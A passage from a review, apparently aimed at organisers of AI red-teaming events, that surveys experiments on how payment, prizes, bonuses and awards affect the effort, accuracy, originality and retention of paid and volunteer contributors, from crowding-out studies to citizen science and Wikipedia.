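In both experiments, people did worse for a tiny payment than for none. On the test, a larger payment produced the best scores. In the collection, pairs paid 10 percent collected roughly as much as unpaid pairs, so an organiser would have gained nothing by paying them.

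The tiny payment lowered the average test score by 5.3 answers, and about two-thirds of that drop came from the five additional students who scored below 16 when paid. Among students who scored at least 16, the average was 33.1 without payment and 30.7 with it, a gap that chance could explain. Rydval and Ortmann believe that the lowest scorers were refusing to try, perhaps because they found three cents insulting. In the collection experiment, the payment seems to have affected keen participants too. Among pairs offered 1 percent, the ten most successful collected an average of 316 shekels, compared with 439 for the ten most successful unpaid pairs.

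The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. Even if the tiny payments had made no difference, chance would have produced gaps as large as the main ones nearly one time in ten. In the collection experiment, each offer went to only two groups of 15 pairs, so differences between the groups may have affected the result.

Rydval and Ortmann used the same test scores to compare the effect of pay with the differences between students. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 shekel lifted the median score from 24 to 37. Among students who all earned 1 shekel, someone three-quarters of the way up the ranking also scored 13 points more than someone a quarter of the way up. They attributed this second gap mainly to ability. If red-teaming is similar, recruiting better testers could achieve as much as paying the same testers properly.

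DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort*, looked for the same harm in a much larger experiment. They recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each received $1 to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring one point per pair of presses. Compared with no extra pay, a cent for every 100 points raised effort by 33 percent. Even a tenth of that rate, which gave most people about two cents, raised it by 24 percent.

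Both results may be right. People on Mechanical Turk had come to earn money and were used to tiny sums, so a cent or two probably did not insult them. The Israeli pupils had come to help a charity. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) followed up the earlier work and concluded that the best explanation was what an offer leaves unstated. If nobody mentions pay for results, people work as hard as they think the situation calls for, and a price replaces that understanding. They also found that large payments did not displace people's own motivation.

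The effect of an offer is hard to predict. Gneezy and Rustichini asked other students to act as employers, and 87 percent of them chose to pay the tenth of a shekel out of their own earnings, although it made test-takers do worse. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict their results, and the experts made the opposite mistake, expecting the lowest rate to reduce effort by 12 percent on average. An organiser planning a small reward would do better to try it on a few testers first.

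Replications of other experiments have also had varied results. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, a replication database entry, lists a successful replication of a 2017 study in which incentives discouraged giving. FORRT's *Effort for Payment* describes a mixed result from 3,302 people, who were more sensitive to the value of a reward when it was cash than when it was goods. An organiser who can spend only a few dollars per tester may therefore be safer giving out stickers or T-shirts instead of cash.

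The database also covers experiments on paying citizens to help with public services, which is closer to a civic red-teaming exercise. In the original experiments, listed under FORRT's *Financial Rewards Do Not Stimulate Coproduction*, small rewards made no difference, and much larger ones made people only slightly more willing to help. In a 2025 replication listed there, modest rewards made people more willing to help plan a service, and larger rewards added nothing. Money did little to make them more willing to help deliver it.

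### Helping in public

Blood donors and charity collectors may care what others think of them, but most of these experiments did not vary who was watching. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier varied this in a 2009 study. Participants pressed keyboard keys to earn donations for a charity. Some worked in private, while others knew they would have to tell the group how they had done. In each setting, the experimenters also paid some participants.

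Payment made people work harder in private but not in public. Unpaid participants already worked harder in public than in private, presumably to make a good impression. In public, money gave people another reason to work but made their effort look less generous, as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts. The experiment measured effort but could not measure care, because pressing keys takes no judgement.

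Cash may therefore add least where volunteers already have an audience, such as on a public leaderboard at an unpaid civic event. Organisers might avoid the problem by paying privately or by letting testers direct their reward to a charity, as the Swedish students could.

Encouragement can increase effort without any payment for results. DellaVigna and Pope told some participants how well other people had done, and some that the work mattered. These messages raised effort by 15 to 21 percent, slightly less than the smallest piece rate did. For two other groups, the experimenters gave a charity either one cent or ten cents per 100 points scored, and both groups worked equally hard. They seem to have valued helping in itself, largely regardless of how much good it did. If testers are similar, telling them that their reports will be used should motivate them, but exaggerating the benefits will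 not motivate them further.

### Interest after the payments stop

A payment that works while it lasts could still leave people less willing to help afterwards. Psychologists have studied this since 1971, when Edward Deci had students play with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. As Gneezy and Rustichini recount, Deci paid one group for solving puzzles in the second session only. In the third session, when everyone could do as they liked, that group spent less time on the puzzle than students who had never been paid. The time students chose to spend on the puzzle was the measure of their intrinsic motivation, meaning the wish to do something for its own interest.

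In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. Rewards for working on a task lowered later interest by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. A drop of 0.28 would put the average rewarded person at about the 39th percentile of the unrewarded group. Praise raised interest by 0.33 standard deviations.

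Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce disputed this in a 2001 meta-analysis. They separated interesting tasks from dull ones and found that rewards made people more willing to continue with the dull ones. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced people's interest if they were expected and only loosely tied to performance. Rewards closely tied to performance left interest unchanged or increased it.

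Both teams found that praise helps and that expected rewards can reduce interest in an enjoyable task. They disagreed mainly about paying for good performance. The results from Cameron's team suggest that a bounty for excellent reports would do no harm, whereas Deci's team would expect some loss of interest.

Both teams relied mostly on short experiments in which people received one reward for one task. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that behaviourists, psychologists who explain behaviour by past rewards, objected early on that a single reward cannot show what happens when rewards continue for months. They also note that these experimenters gave little attention to how well people performed. A tester who stops when the money stops may have done excellent work until then. An organiser who runs one event will care mainly about that work, while one who hopes for unpaid reports all year would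 lose more if testers stopped.

Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford examined performance in a 2014 meta-analysis covering more than 200,000 people. Incentives better predicted how much work people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted its quality. Intrinsic motivation also mattered less to performance when incentives were tied directly to performance.

In red-teaming, this would mean that payment is a good way to get more prompts tested, but that original, well-documented findings depend more on interest in the work. Such a prediction does not show that payment lowers quality, however, because people who enjoy a task may also be better at it, and could remain so once they are paid.

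### Journal referees

Refereeing for a journal is much like careful testing. An expert spends several hours looking for faults in someone else's work, usually for free, and writes a report for the editor. The editor knows when the report arrives but cannot easily tell how many faults the referee missed. If payment displaces the goodwill behind careful unpaid work, the effect should appear in refereeing.

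In an experiment published in 2014, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The first had six weeks to submit a report and the second had four. The third also had four weeks but could earn $100 by meeting the deadline. The fourth learned that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

The median referee took 48 days with the six-week deadline and 36 days with the four-week one. The $100 saved about eight more days, and publicity saved about two and a half. Shortening the deadline, which required no payment, therefore saved more time than the cash did. Nearly half of the referees in the cash group sent their reports between the reminder email and the deadline.

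The experimenters also checked for possible harms from payment. Referees offered cash were no less likely to agree to review, and they did not neglect other journals to earn the money. Their reports were slightly shorter, but editors followed their recommendations as often as those of other referees. After the payments ended, referees who had been paid were no slower than those who had been given only a four-week deadline throughout.

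This is the strongest evidence in the refereeing research against a lasting loss of motivation, and it comes from people doing skilled work that they normally do for free. It is weaker evidence about how carefully they worked. Nobody had planted errors in the manuscripts, so the experimenters could not calculate what share of errors the referees caught, and an editor may follow the advice of a referee who overlooked something serious. The referees were also probably less inclined to rush than an anonymous tester paid for speed would be, because they had put their names to reports for an editor in their own field and so had more to lose.

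The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested a larger payment and published the results in 2025. It offered $250 per review in some of its 715 invitations to reviewers. Of those offered money, about 53 percent accepted and half completed a review, compared with 48 percent and 42 percent of the others. The paid reviews took a median of 11 days instead of 12, and the journal found no difference in quality.

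The payment increased the number of reports, but it was expensive because most of the people who took the money would have reviewed for nothing. For every 100 invitations with an offer, the journal paid for 50 reports, eight more than it would have received without paying, so each additional report cost nearly $1,600. An organiser who starts paying existing volunteers has the same problem. If 42 out of 100 people would test for free, a payment that raises the number to 50 may be worthwhile only when extra testers are very valuable.

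Another journal, *Biology Open*, reported a far larger gain in speed in 2025. It paid a group of recruited reviewers £220 per report, and authors received a first decision in under a week on average, compared with more than a month under the usual system. But the journal had chosen these reviewers for a fast service, and they knew this when they signed up. The trial shows that an organiser can get a quick response by combining payment, recruitment and a clear agreement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

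Payment did not produce obviously careless reviews in any of the three trials. That should reassure organisers who hire identifiable experts and read their work. It is less relevant to open bounties, where a stranger can send in as many reports as they like.

### People who turn the money down

An average can hide large differences between people. In the refereeing experiment, tenured professors responded less than others to cash and deadlines, and more to publicity. They have secure jobs and good salaries, so $100 may mean little to them, while a reputation for lateness could embarrass them.

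Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Table*, surveyed 1,116 academics, mostly doctoral students and university staff. The median respondent took about seven minutes. At the end, each respondent could take a $5 electronic gift card, enter a lottery with a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card, or decline to be paid.

A quarter of the respondents chose the $5, 57 percent chose the lottery, and the remaining 18 percent refused both. Refusal varied most with age. Just over 1 percent of people under 30 refused, compared with more than 40 percent of those in their fifties. Even people who accepted a reward did not always want it much. Nine months later, 24 percent of the gift cards were unused, including nine of the 36 worth $100.

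People may refuse money for reasons other than altruism. Alston and colleagues think the trouble of claiming a small reward mattered more. Most people prefer a certain $5 to a gamble worth the same on average, but in this study more than twice as many chose the gamble for $100 as chose the $5, perhaps because only $100 seemed worth filling in a form for. If older people had been refusing the money out of generosity, they should have been more likely than younger people to complete the survey, but they were not. Some employers also forbid staff to accept payment.

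The refusals show that the same offer can be an incentive to one person and a nuisance to another. They are not evidence that payment drives people away, because everyone who refused had already completed the survey. At a red-teaming event, a $50 gift card might persuade a student to stay for another two hours but make no difference to a senior security researcher, who would rather avoid the paperwork. A small average effect of payment could therefore be the result of a large effect on the students and none on the researchers.

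Alston and colleagues recommend giving participants an explicit way to decline payment. This saves money that would go to people who do not want it, and it lets researchers check whether those people behave differently. An organiser of a public exercise could do the same by asking testers privately, after they have submitted their reports, whether they want the payment. This would keep refusals from becoming a public display and let the organiser compare how carefully those who accepted and those who declined had worked.

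## Experiments on pay, accuracy and originality

Experimenters who know the right answers in advance can count both misses and false alarms, which the editors in the refereeing trials could not do. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) paid people to repeat a search for distant planets that other people had done as volunteers, with simulated planets hidden in the data.

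### Paid and unpaid planet hunters

The volunteers belonged to Planet Hunters, a project in which members of the public search data from the Kepler space telescope. Kepler measured the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. A planet passing in front of a star causes a small dip in a graph of the star's brightness. To a distant observer, Jupiter would block about 1 percent of the Sun's light and the Earth about 0.01 percent. Brightness also varies for other reasons, so even careful searchers miss real dips and mark false ones.

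Mao and colleagues chose 1,000 star records, each covering about 35 days. Of these, 250 contained up to six simulated dips, and the other 750 had no known planets. The easiest dips were five times as deep as the random variation around them, and the hardest were no deeper than that variation. Searchers drew a box around anything that looked like a planet. The experimenters measured precision (the share of boxes that were correct) and recall (the share of dips found).

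The experimenters recruited 356 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly offered each of them one of three rates: 3.31 cents per record examined, 8 cents per minute, or 1.97 cents per mark, whether or not the mark was correct. They chose these rates to make every offer worth roughly $5 an hour, after a pilot with higher rates in which people paid per mark earned almost $11 an hour on average and some earned more than $30.

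Depending on how they were paid, people who cared only about money could have skipped through the records, marked everything or sat idle. The experimenters therefore made people spend at least five seconds on each record, allowed at most eight marks per record, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. People could stop at any time before reaching the limit of an hour or 200 records.

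| | Volunteers | Paid per record | Paid per minute | Paid per mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 65.6% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 63.5% |
| Recall | 51.8% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 48.5% |
| Marks per record | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Seconds per record | Not comparable | 21 | 35 | 28 |
| Average records per session | Not given | 61 | 46 | 39 |
| Median session | Not given | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
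| Cost per record | None | 3.3 cents | 4.6 cents | 3.7 cents |

People paid per mark made 41 percent more marks than people paid per minute but found about the same share of the dips. Almost all of the extra marks must therefore have been false or repeats of correct ones. The group paid per mark made about 2,500 extra marks over the 4,629 records it examined. An astronomer who needed 30 seconds to dismiss each one would spend 21 hours on them, although the whole group earned only about $170.

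The fall in precision from 71 to 64 percent understates the problem, because these figures seem to cover only the records with simulated planets. In the other three-quarters of the records, every mark was a false alarm. Even if every simulated record had contained the maximum of six dips, at most about 38 percent of all marks could have been correct when people were paid per mark, compared with 55 percent when they were paid per minute.

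Most of these people were probably not cheating, since they averaged about two marks per record and could have claimed eight. Mao and colleagues had suspected that paying per mark would lead honest people to see more dips in an ambiguous graph. Red-teamers make similar judgements when they decide whether a tasteless joke or a vague answer about explosives counts as a failure. Paying them for each report submitted would probably bias those judgements too.

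People paid per record worked fastest and missed the most dips, especially the hardest ones. People paid per minute spent over 60 percent longer on each record and were the most precise. They also worked twice as long as people paid per mark, although both groups earned $4.80 an hour. Because this extra care cost money, an organiser with a fixed budget and plenty of records would find about 27 percent more dips by paying per record. Paying for time makes more sense when false alarms are expensive to check, or when nobody will look at the same record again.

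The volunteers had the highest recall and were about as precise as people paid per record. On the easiest records, they were less precise than people paid per record or per minute, but on the hardest, they were more precise than people paid per record or per mark. The groups differed in more than pay. Some volunteers were amateur astronomers who wrote their own analysis software, while the paid workers had only a short tutorial. The volunteers also used different software that asked extra questions.

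The comparison therefore shows that paid strangers can match a volunteer crowd after brief training. It does not show what would happen if Planet Hunters began to pay its volunteers, or how long volunteers keep contributing.

Apart from the terms they were offered, the paid workers had another reason to be careful, because an employer on Mechanical Turk can reject work, leaving the worker unpaid and with a lower approval rating. When the experimenters asked why they had stopped, 67 people said they were worried about the quality of their work, which was the most common answer, and only 27 complained about the pay. Some stopped early to avoid rejection, while others did not want to provide bad data. Red-teamers who do not know whether their findings count may also stop early, so quick feedback could keep them going without higher pay.

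Searching for planets is like red-teaming in that real finds are rare and many cases are ambiguous. But the planet hunters were shown where to look, and each record took them about half a minute to review. A red-teamer has to think of what to try, and may need hours to find out whether an odd answer is part of a pattern.

### When more money buys better work

Mao and colleagues varied what people were paid for while keeping hourly pay similar, whereas other experimenters have varied the amount. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that people on Mechanical Turk completed more tasks when each one paid more, but their work was no better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate did not motivate them to take more care. Rogstadius and colleagues observed something similar about pay and quality in 2011.

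In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found that more money could improve quality. They paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Some people received an extra dollar regardless of how they did, while others received it only if they found 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more typos than people offered no extra money. The conditional bonus was cheaper because many people did not earn it, so total pay averaged 97 cents per person instead of $1.50.

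The threat of rejection may explain why the unconditional dollar worked. Ho and colleagues promised some people their basic pay if they found one typo. Among people not offered a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those who weren't. Workers seem to treat ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk as partly dependent on quality, so a higher payment gives them more to lose. In earlier experiments, easy tasks or detailed instructions may have left people less unsure about what would be accepted. A red-teaming event that pays everyone for attending also removes that doubt, so organisers have little reason to expect a larger attendance fee to make testers more careful.

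A five-cent bonus made almost no difference, while each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. People improved when they had to find 25 or 75 percent of the typos that others found to earn the bonus, but they did not clearly improve when they had to find all of them. Some may have given up because the target seemed out of reach. A red-teaming prize that requires a single prompt to defeat every safeguard could discourage ordinary testers in the same way.

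Another of the experiments took false alarms into account, which counting typos does not do. Ho and colleagues showed 800 people 20 pairs of pictures, half of them identical, and asked which pairs differed. Reporting a difference that wasn't there counted as much against people as missing one. People who could earn a dollar for getting 80 percent right did better than people who received the dollar unconditionally. This supports accuracy-based bonuses for red-teaming, provided that the organiser can tell which reports are true.

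Bonuses had little or no effect when people copied out handwriting or transcribed heavily accented speech. The handwriting was easy enough that people already got 95 percent of the words right. The speech was harder, with accuracy at 75 percent, but people who spent longer on it did no better. Their hearing or knowledge of the accent probably limited them more than their effort did. In proofreading and comparing pictures, by contrast, people who spent longer were more accurate.

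Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial with fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better work. If they do not, a bonus is unlikely to help. Extra time probably improves some red-teaming tasks but not others. Almost anyone can rerun a prompt 20 times and record the answers, so a bonus should improve documentation. Inventing a new jailbreak may depend more on skill, in which case the organiser needs to recruit different people.

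Changing the pay rate during an event may affect the quality of testers' work. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun in which the size of a bonus made no difference to quality, but raising or lowering it within a session did, and quality fell when the payment fell. The judges at DEF CON had good reason to stop paying $50 for jailbreaks after the first day, but cutting a reward partway through an event may also make the testers who stay more careless.

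An organiser who does not know the right answers can still pay for accuracy. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, found that people judged material more accurately when their pay depended on predicting how their peers would answer. This method could suit a panel that decides whether a chatbot's reply is abusive. It would be a poor way to pay testers who search for flaws, because anyone who found something nobody else had noticed would lose money.

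### Accurate people who do not volunteer

Payment can also improve results by changing who contributes. In *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (2023), Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues created an online game in which people collected coins on islands and travelled between them on nine types of ferry, which ran at different speeds. Players could rate each ride to help others choose, but they earned nothing for doing so. In half of the game, the experimenters added a bonus for each rating, accurate or not.

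The bonus doubled the share of rides that players rated, from 35 to 70 percent. Players who rated more often when offered money were also more accurate. On average, the ferry's speed explained 44 percent of the variation in their ratings, compared with 20 percent for players whose behaviour the bonus did not change. A simpler version of the game, in which players pulled levers that paid out different numbers of coins, produced a similar gap, 65 percent compared with 31 percent.

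The bonus did not seem to make anyone more careful. In groups where it ended halfway through, the players it had influenced submitted 803 ratings before it ended and 276 after, but the accuracy of those ratings barely changed. The bonus brought in more ratings from people who were already accurate, which is a selection effect. In a simulation based on the ratings, players needed about 80 turns with the bonus, and more than 500 without it, to learn which ferry was faster in half of all comparisons.

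These reluctant raters were not obviously more skilled. Tchernichovski and colleagues had everyone estimate the number of matches in a series of pictures, and the results did little to predict who would rate ferries well. The main difference they found was that people who rated without a bonus tended to give higher scores. The bonus brought in people who were more critical, and their ratings offset the higher scores.

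A red-teaming organiser could have the same problem in reverse if the keenest volunteers already distrust AI and treat every odd answer as a danger. Paying people with no strong opinion might then make the reports more balanced. But the experiment is weak evidence that money would attract experts who ignore unpaid events. Everyone in it was already earning about $9 an hour on Mechanical Turk, and "volunteering" only meant giving a rating for no extra pay. The analysis also left out more than 40 percent of recruits, mostly because the game would not run in their browser.

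Money may not be the only way to attract less enthusiastic contributors. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* reports that people's voluntary reviews of their employers differed from compulsory ones. Relatively high payments reduced this bias, and so did an appeal to help others. An organiser with little money could therefore try explaining why reports from indifferent or satisfied users are useful.

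### Contests for original ideas

Red-teamers also need imagination, and many psychologists have argued that rewards can damage it. Bradler, Neckermann and Warnke (2016), in *Incentivizing Creativity*, tested this in an experiment with more than 1,100 people in Germany. Some moved on-screen sliders to the middle of a scale. Others had three minutes to list unusual uses for an object such as a tin can. They scored a point for each workable use, a point for each different category of use, and one or two originality points for a use that few others suggested. Using the can as a scarecrow earned both originality points, while using it as a television earned nothing.

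Four people worked for a fifth, who acted as their employer and earned money from their scores. After a first round on fixed pay, some employers could fund a contest that gave €6 to each of the two best workers. Others could give all four workers a gift of €3 each. Both rewards cost €12, but only the contest paid according to performance.

The contest raised scores by about 0.7 standard deviations in both tasks, enough to move an average person to roughly the 76th percentile of the group without rewards. In the creative task, people listed uses from more categories, and original uses made up a slightly larger share of their scores. The gift produced a small improvement in the slider task and none in the creative task.

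Bradler and colleagues argue that the gift failed because people could not tell how much their ideas would earn the employer. In a further experiment, they told people the value of their ideas and let them decide how much of it to pass on to the employer. People who had received a gift passed on more money but did not produce better ideas. A flat thank-you payment may therefore increase testers' goodwill towards an organiser without making their reports more original.

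The contest also did not appear to reduce people's interest. In a final round without rewards, the winners still scored about half a standard deviation higher than comparable people who had never been in a contest, and the losers did no worse than before. This is reassuring for a short event, but the whole experiment took place within a 75-minute session.

The scoring rewarded much of what a red-teaming organiser wants, including variety and originality. A tester who earns a bonus for each new kind of AI failure faces similar incentives. But participants who thought of a sensible new use for a tin can could expect to score, whereas a red-teamer may try 50 clever prompts and get 50 refusals. Suggesting an impossible use also wasted little time, while a convincing but false report can take hours to check.

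Contests may be less useful when the goal is vague. *Creativity and Incentives*, by Charness and Grieco, compared closed tasks, with preset goals and constraints, to open tasks with no restrictions. In an example from Quartz's *Can you pay people to be more creative?*, the most creative work won $9 on top of $5 for turning up. Judges who did not know whose work they were scoring gave higher scores when people competed for prizes on closed tasks, but not significantly higher scores on open tasks. Charness and Grieco also found that ranking people against their peers, without any money, improved work on both kinds of task.

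This need not contradict the tin-can experiment, where people worked with a specific object and knew how they would score points. Red-teaming can be open or closed too. Finding one prompt that makes a model answer five specified biology questions is a closed task, and a cash prize suits it. Looking for harms that nobody has thought of is much more open. An organiser who wants the open kind of search could try ranking reports publicly for originality before spending more on prizes.

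### One large prize or several small ones

An organiser who offers prizes must decide how to divide the money. *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) describes a contest in Mexico, run with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific, in which entrants had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics share medical equipment. After 93 individuals and 39 teams had signed up, the experimenters randomly assigned them to two competitions. One awarded $15,000 to the best entry, while the other divided the same amount among the ten best, with $6,000 for first place and $600 each for fifth to tenth place.

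About a third of the entrants submitted something in each competition, and overall quality was similar. Entries were more novel when there was only one prize, averaging 3.2 out of 5 for novelty compared with 2.6. An unusual design is more likely to fail completely but may also be more likely to come first, so entrants have more reason to take that risk when only first place pays. The difference in novelty was largest among entrants who were more willing to gamble, which fits this explanation.

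The experimenters received only 42 submissions and had planned for about twice as many participants. If the prizes made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in novelty this large about one time in 25. The gap seemed larger for teams than for individuals, but each group had so few entries that this is only weak evidence.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Creativity Contest* describes an experiment on employees' ideas that found a similar trade-off. Dividing the same money into more prizes produced more ideas per person, but they were less novel and no more useful. When peers rather than managers judged the ideas, people submitted more of them, but they were less useful and less creative. A large red-teaming event that asks participants to judge one another's reports to save time could therefore receive more reports but fewer worth reading.

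A single large prize looks better for finding one unusual attack, while several prizes may suit an organiser who wants many reports, but neither experiment measured coverage. Entrants in Mexico also signed up before learning how the money would be divided. In a later survey, people in both competitions said they preferred several prizes, so advertising a single prize from the start might have discouraged some of them from entering.

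### Bonuses when a team may get stuck

Every entrant in a design contest can submit something, but a red-teamer may work for hours and find nothing. Teams in an escape room also risk failure, since they must solve a series of puzzles within an hour to get out. In *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2018) studied more than 700 teams of paying customers at an escape room. They offered some teams a bonus worth about €10 a person for finishing within 45 minutes. Those teams were more than twice as likely to finish in that time.

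These customers had paid to solve puzzles for fun, so money might be expected to spoil their enjoyment. The experimenters checked whether the ambitious 45-minute target was hiding such an effect. Mentioning the target without offering money did not produce the improvement, but a bonus for finishing within the normal hour did. The bonus also more than doubled the share of successful teams among 268 groups of students the experimenters had hired to play.

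Part of the improvement may have come from better organisation. Student teams with a bonus wanted more leadership, so Englmaier and colleagues encouraged some customer teams to choose a leader but offered them no money. This improved performance by about as much as the bonus had. Organisers of team red-teaming events could try this at almost no cost.

Two of the main difficulties of red-teaming are that the flaw may not exist and that testers can mistake an odd answer for success. The escape room has neither difficulty, because its designers guarantee a solution and the door opens when a team finds it. The experiment therefore supports paying people to persist with hard problems, but it provides no evidence about how carefully they would check their findings.

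Every team could ask staff for up to five hints without losing the bonus. The hired students asked for significantly more hints when offered the bonus, but paying customers did not. In red-teaming, the closest equivalent to a hint is a jailbreak that someone else has already published. If a bonus pays the same for a copied attack as for an original one, hired testers have good reason to start by copying.

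## What keeps volunteers contributing

Most experiments on pay and quality last an hour or two, so they provide little evidence about whether people come back. Citizen-science projects, where members of the public do unpaid research tasks, run for years and record each visit. Many are on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers label images, transcribe old documents and search data for scientists. Researchers have used records from Zooniverse and similar platforms to measure how long volunteers stay interested, and have run trials there and on Wikipedia to find out what keeps them interested longer.

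### A small group does most of the work

Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, tracked 180 days of contributions to each of the seven projects that Zooniverse launched in 2010. About 100,000 volunteers gave almost 130,000 hours. Planet Hunters, whose volunteers Mao and colleagues compared with paid workers, received more than 54,000 of those hours. The smallest project, a search for exploding stars, received about 1,900.

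Sauermann and Franzoni estimated in two ways what this work would have cost. It came to $1.55 million at $12 an hour, a typical wage for an undergraduate research assistant in the United States, and $1.54 million at the rates people earn for similar tasks on Mechanical Turk. The actual saving was smaller, because Zooniverse has its own running costs. The total is only about $15 per volunteer, so giving everyone a thank-you T-shirt could cost as much as the work was worth.

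Few volunteers were close to that average. Across the seven projects, 73 percent never returned after their first day, and they did only 15 percent of the work. The most active tenth did 79 percent. If 1,000 people made 10,000 classifications in this pattern, the top 100 would average 79 each and the other 900 would average two or three.

The most active volunteers produced more mostly because they put in more hours. They started out no faster than everyone else, and even after speeding up with practice, they needed only 14 percent less time per item. Visits also became less frequent among people who were active on at least seven days, with the average gap growing from about five days at the start to about eight days by the seventh visit.

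Effort across whole projects followed the same course, peaking soon after launch, when Zooniverse told its existing members about the new project, and then declining. New volunteers kept arriving but did not replace the hours lost when earlier ones left. Publicity brought temporary surges, such as one that coincided with a *Time* article about Planet Hunters.

Publicity also drew volunteers to Galaxy Zoo, an older project in which people classify galaxies by shape. Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2010) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that the project's lead scientist appeared on BBC radio in July 2007, and that by the end of the next day more than 35,000 people had made nearly 1.5 million classifications. A graduate student working full time had needed a week to classify 50,000 galaxies. Participation surged again a year later, when newspapers reported that a volunteer had discovered a new kind of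 object.

Over many years, most volunteers leave. In *Quantifying online citizen science*, Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues (2023) collected data on more than 14 million accounts and counted how many were active in June 2021.

| Project | What volunteers do | Accounts | Active in June 2021 | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooniverse | Classify images, transcribe texts | 2,326,955 | 20,748 | 0.9% |
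| Foldit | Solve puzzles about the shapes of proteins | 119,183 | 465 | 0.4% |
| iNaturalist | Record plants and animals | 4,118,955 | 323,476 | 7.9% |
| eBird | Record birds | 695,511 | 341,990 | 49.2% |

The comparison favours the nature projects somewhat, because June is one of their busiest months and many of their users had joined recently. But the gap between eBird and Zooniverse is so large that the type of activity probably matters too. Birdwatchers go out to look at birds anyway, and they only have to record what they see for eBird. Similarly, people who use chatbots every day may keep reporting flaws for longer if they can do so when they notice them than if they have to visit a special testing site in their spare time.

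### Who volunteers, and why

Raddick and colleagues interviewed 22 Galaxy Zoo volunteers and listed 12 reasons for taking part. Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo*, then used the list to survey 10,992 volunteers. Asked for their most important reason, 40 percent chose contributing to original scientific research, followed by interest in astronomy at 12 percent. Fewer than 3 percent chose fun, and only 16 people chose meeting others with similar interests.

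Volunteers rated several reasons highly when they could rate each one separately, so contributing to research was rarely their only motive. The survey also reached an unusual group. Only about 6 percent of volunteers responded to the main invitation, which offered early access to the next version of Galaxy Zoo and so appealed most to people who already liked it. Of the respondents who stated their gender, 82 percent were men. Strasser and colleagues estimated from usernames that 68 percent of Galaxy Zoo participants were men and that about a third were of school age, but the survey excluded anyone under 18.

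Contributing to research was the motive survey respondents chose most often, among both men and women and in every age group, so it would probably have ranked first in a more balanced sample too. It is less certain that this motive keeps people contributing, because the survey asked volunteers about their motives only once and did not compare their answers with how much they went on to do.

Appeals to science attract an unrepresentative part of the public. Nearly 70 percent of the American respondents aged 25 or over had at least a bachelor's degree. Strasser and colleagues found that 80 percent of Foldit players whose profiles mentioned an occupation worked in science or computing. Six of the ten countries with the most Zooniverse volunteers per inhabitant were English-speaking. A red-teaming exercise open to everyone could therefore end up with testers much like the developer's own staff,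 and few who would think to ask questions in less common languages such as Khmer.

A project's subject affects who joins. Men and women use eBird in almost equal numbers, but more than 90 percent of volunteers on SETI@home, which borrows home computers to search for signals from extraterrestrials, were men. *What Do We Know about Young Volunteers?* describes 104 young people on Zooniverse, most of them female, though the sample is too small to establish a general pattern. An organiser who wants a different mix of testers could start by changing the subject of the tests, for example from biology jailbreaks to advice about pregnancy or tenancy law.

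Some subjects may attract hardly any volunteers. In an announcement from Georgia Tech, Sauermann warned that people asked to help with research that seems boring or unimportant "may just prefer to watch television". Volunteers might test a chatbot they use at home but ignore one that processes insurance claims, even if flaws in the insurance chatbot could do more harm. The organiser would then have a better reason to pay people to test it.

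### Awards

Organisers can also try to keep the volunteers they have. Wikipedia editors thank one another with barnstars, small awards posted publicly on the recipient's user page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) tested whether these awards affect how much editors contribute. They selected 200 editors at random from the most active 1 percent, excluding anyone who already had a barnstar. They gave barnstars to a randomly chosen half and counted the edits of all 200 for 90 days.

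At the end of the trial, the median award recipient's score was 2.94 times their number of edits in the month before the trial, compared with 2.21 times for editors without the award. Restivo and van de Rijt describe this as a 60 percent gain, but 2.94 is only 33 percent more than 2.21. The 60 percent figure would be right if both scores also included the month before the trial, since 1.94 is 60 percent more than 1.21. Either way, the typical recipient edited more slowly than before, so the award seems to have slowed a decline in editing rather than made people more active.

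It also kept some editors from leaving. Five of the 100 recipients made no edits during the 90 days, compared with 14 of the 100 non-recipients. A gap that large would occur by chance about three times in 100.

Other editors later gave barnstars to 12 of the recipients but to only two people in the other group. Those 12 had been no more productive than the rest of the recipients, so the first award seems to have attracted further ones by raising the recipients' standing. On a red-teaming platform, early public praise could make a few testers' reputations grow faster than their work deserves. The trial counted edits but did not assess their quality, so it does not show whether recipients became more careful.

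Gallus (2016), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested awards on newcomers to Wikipedia, whom the site has trouble keeping. Newcomers received awards at random, regardless of how much they had done. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which lists the trial in its database, the awards cost almost nothing, and an editor counted as retained in any month when they did anything on the site.

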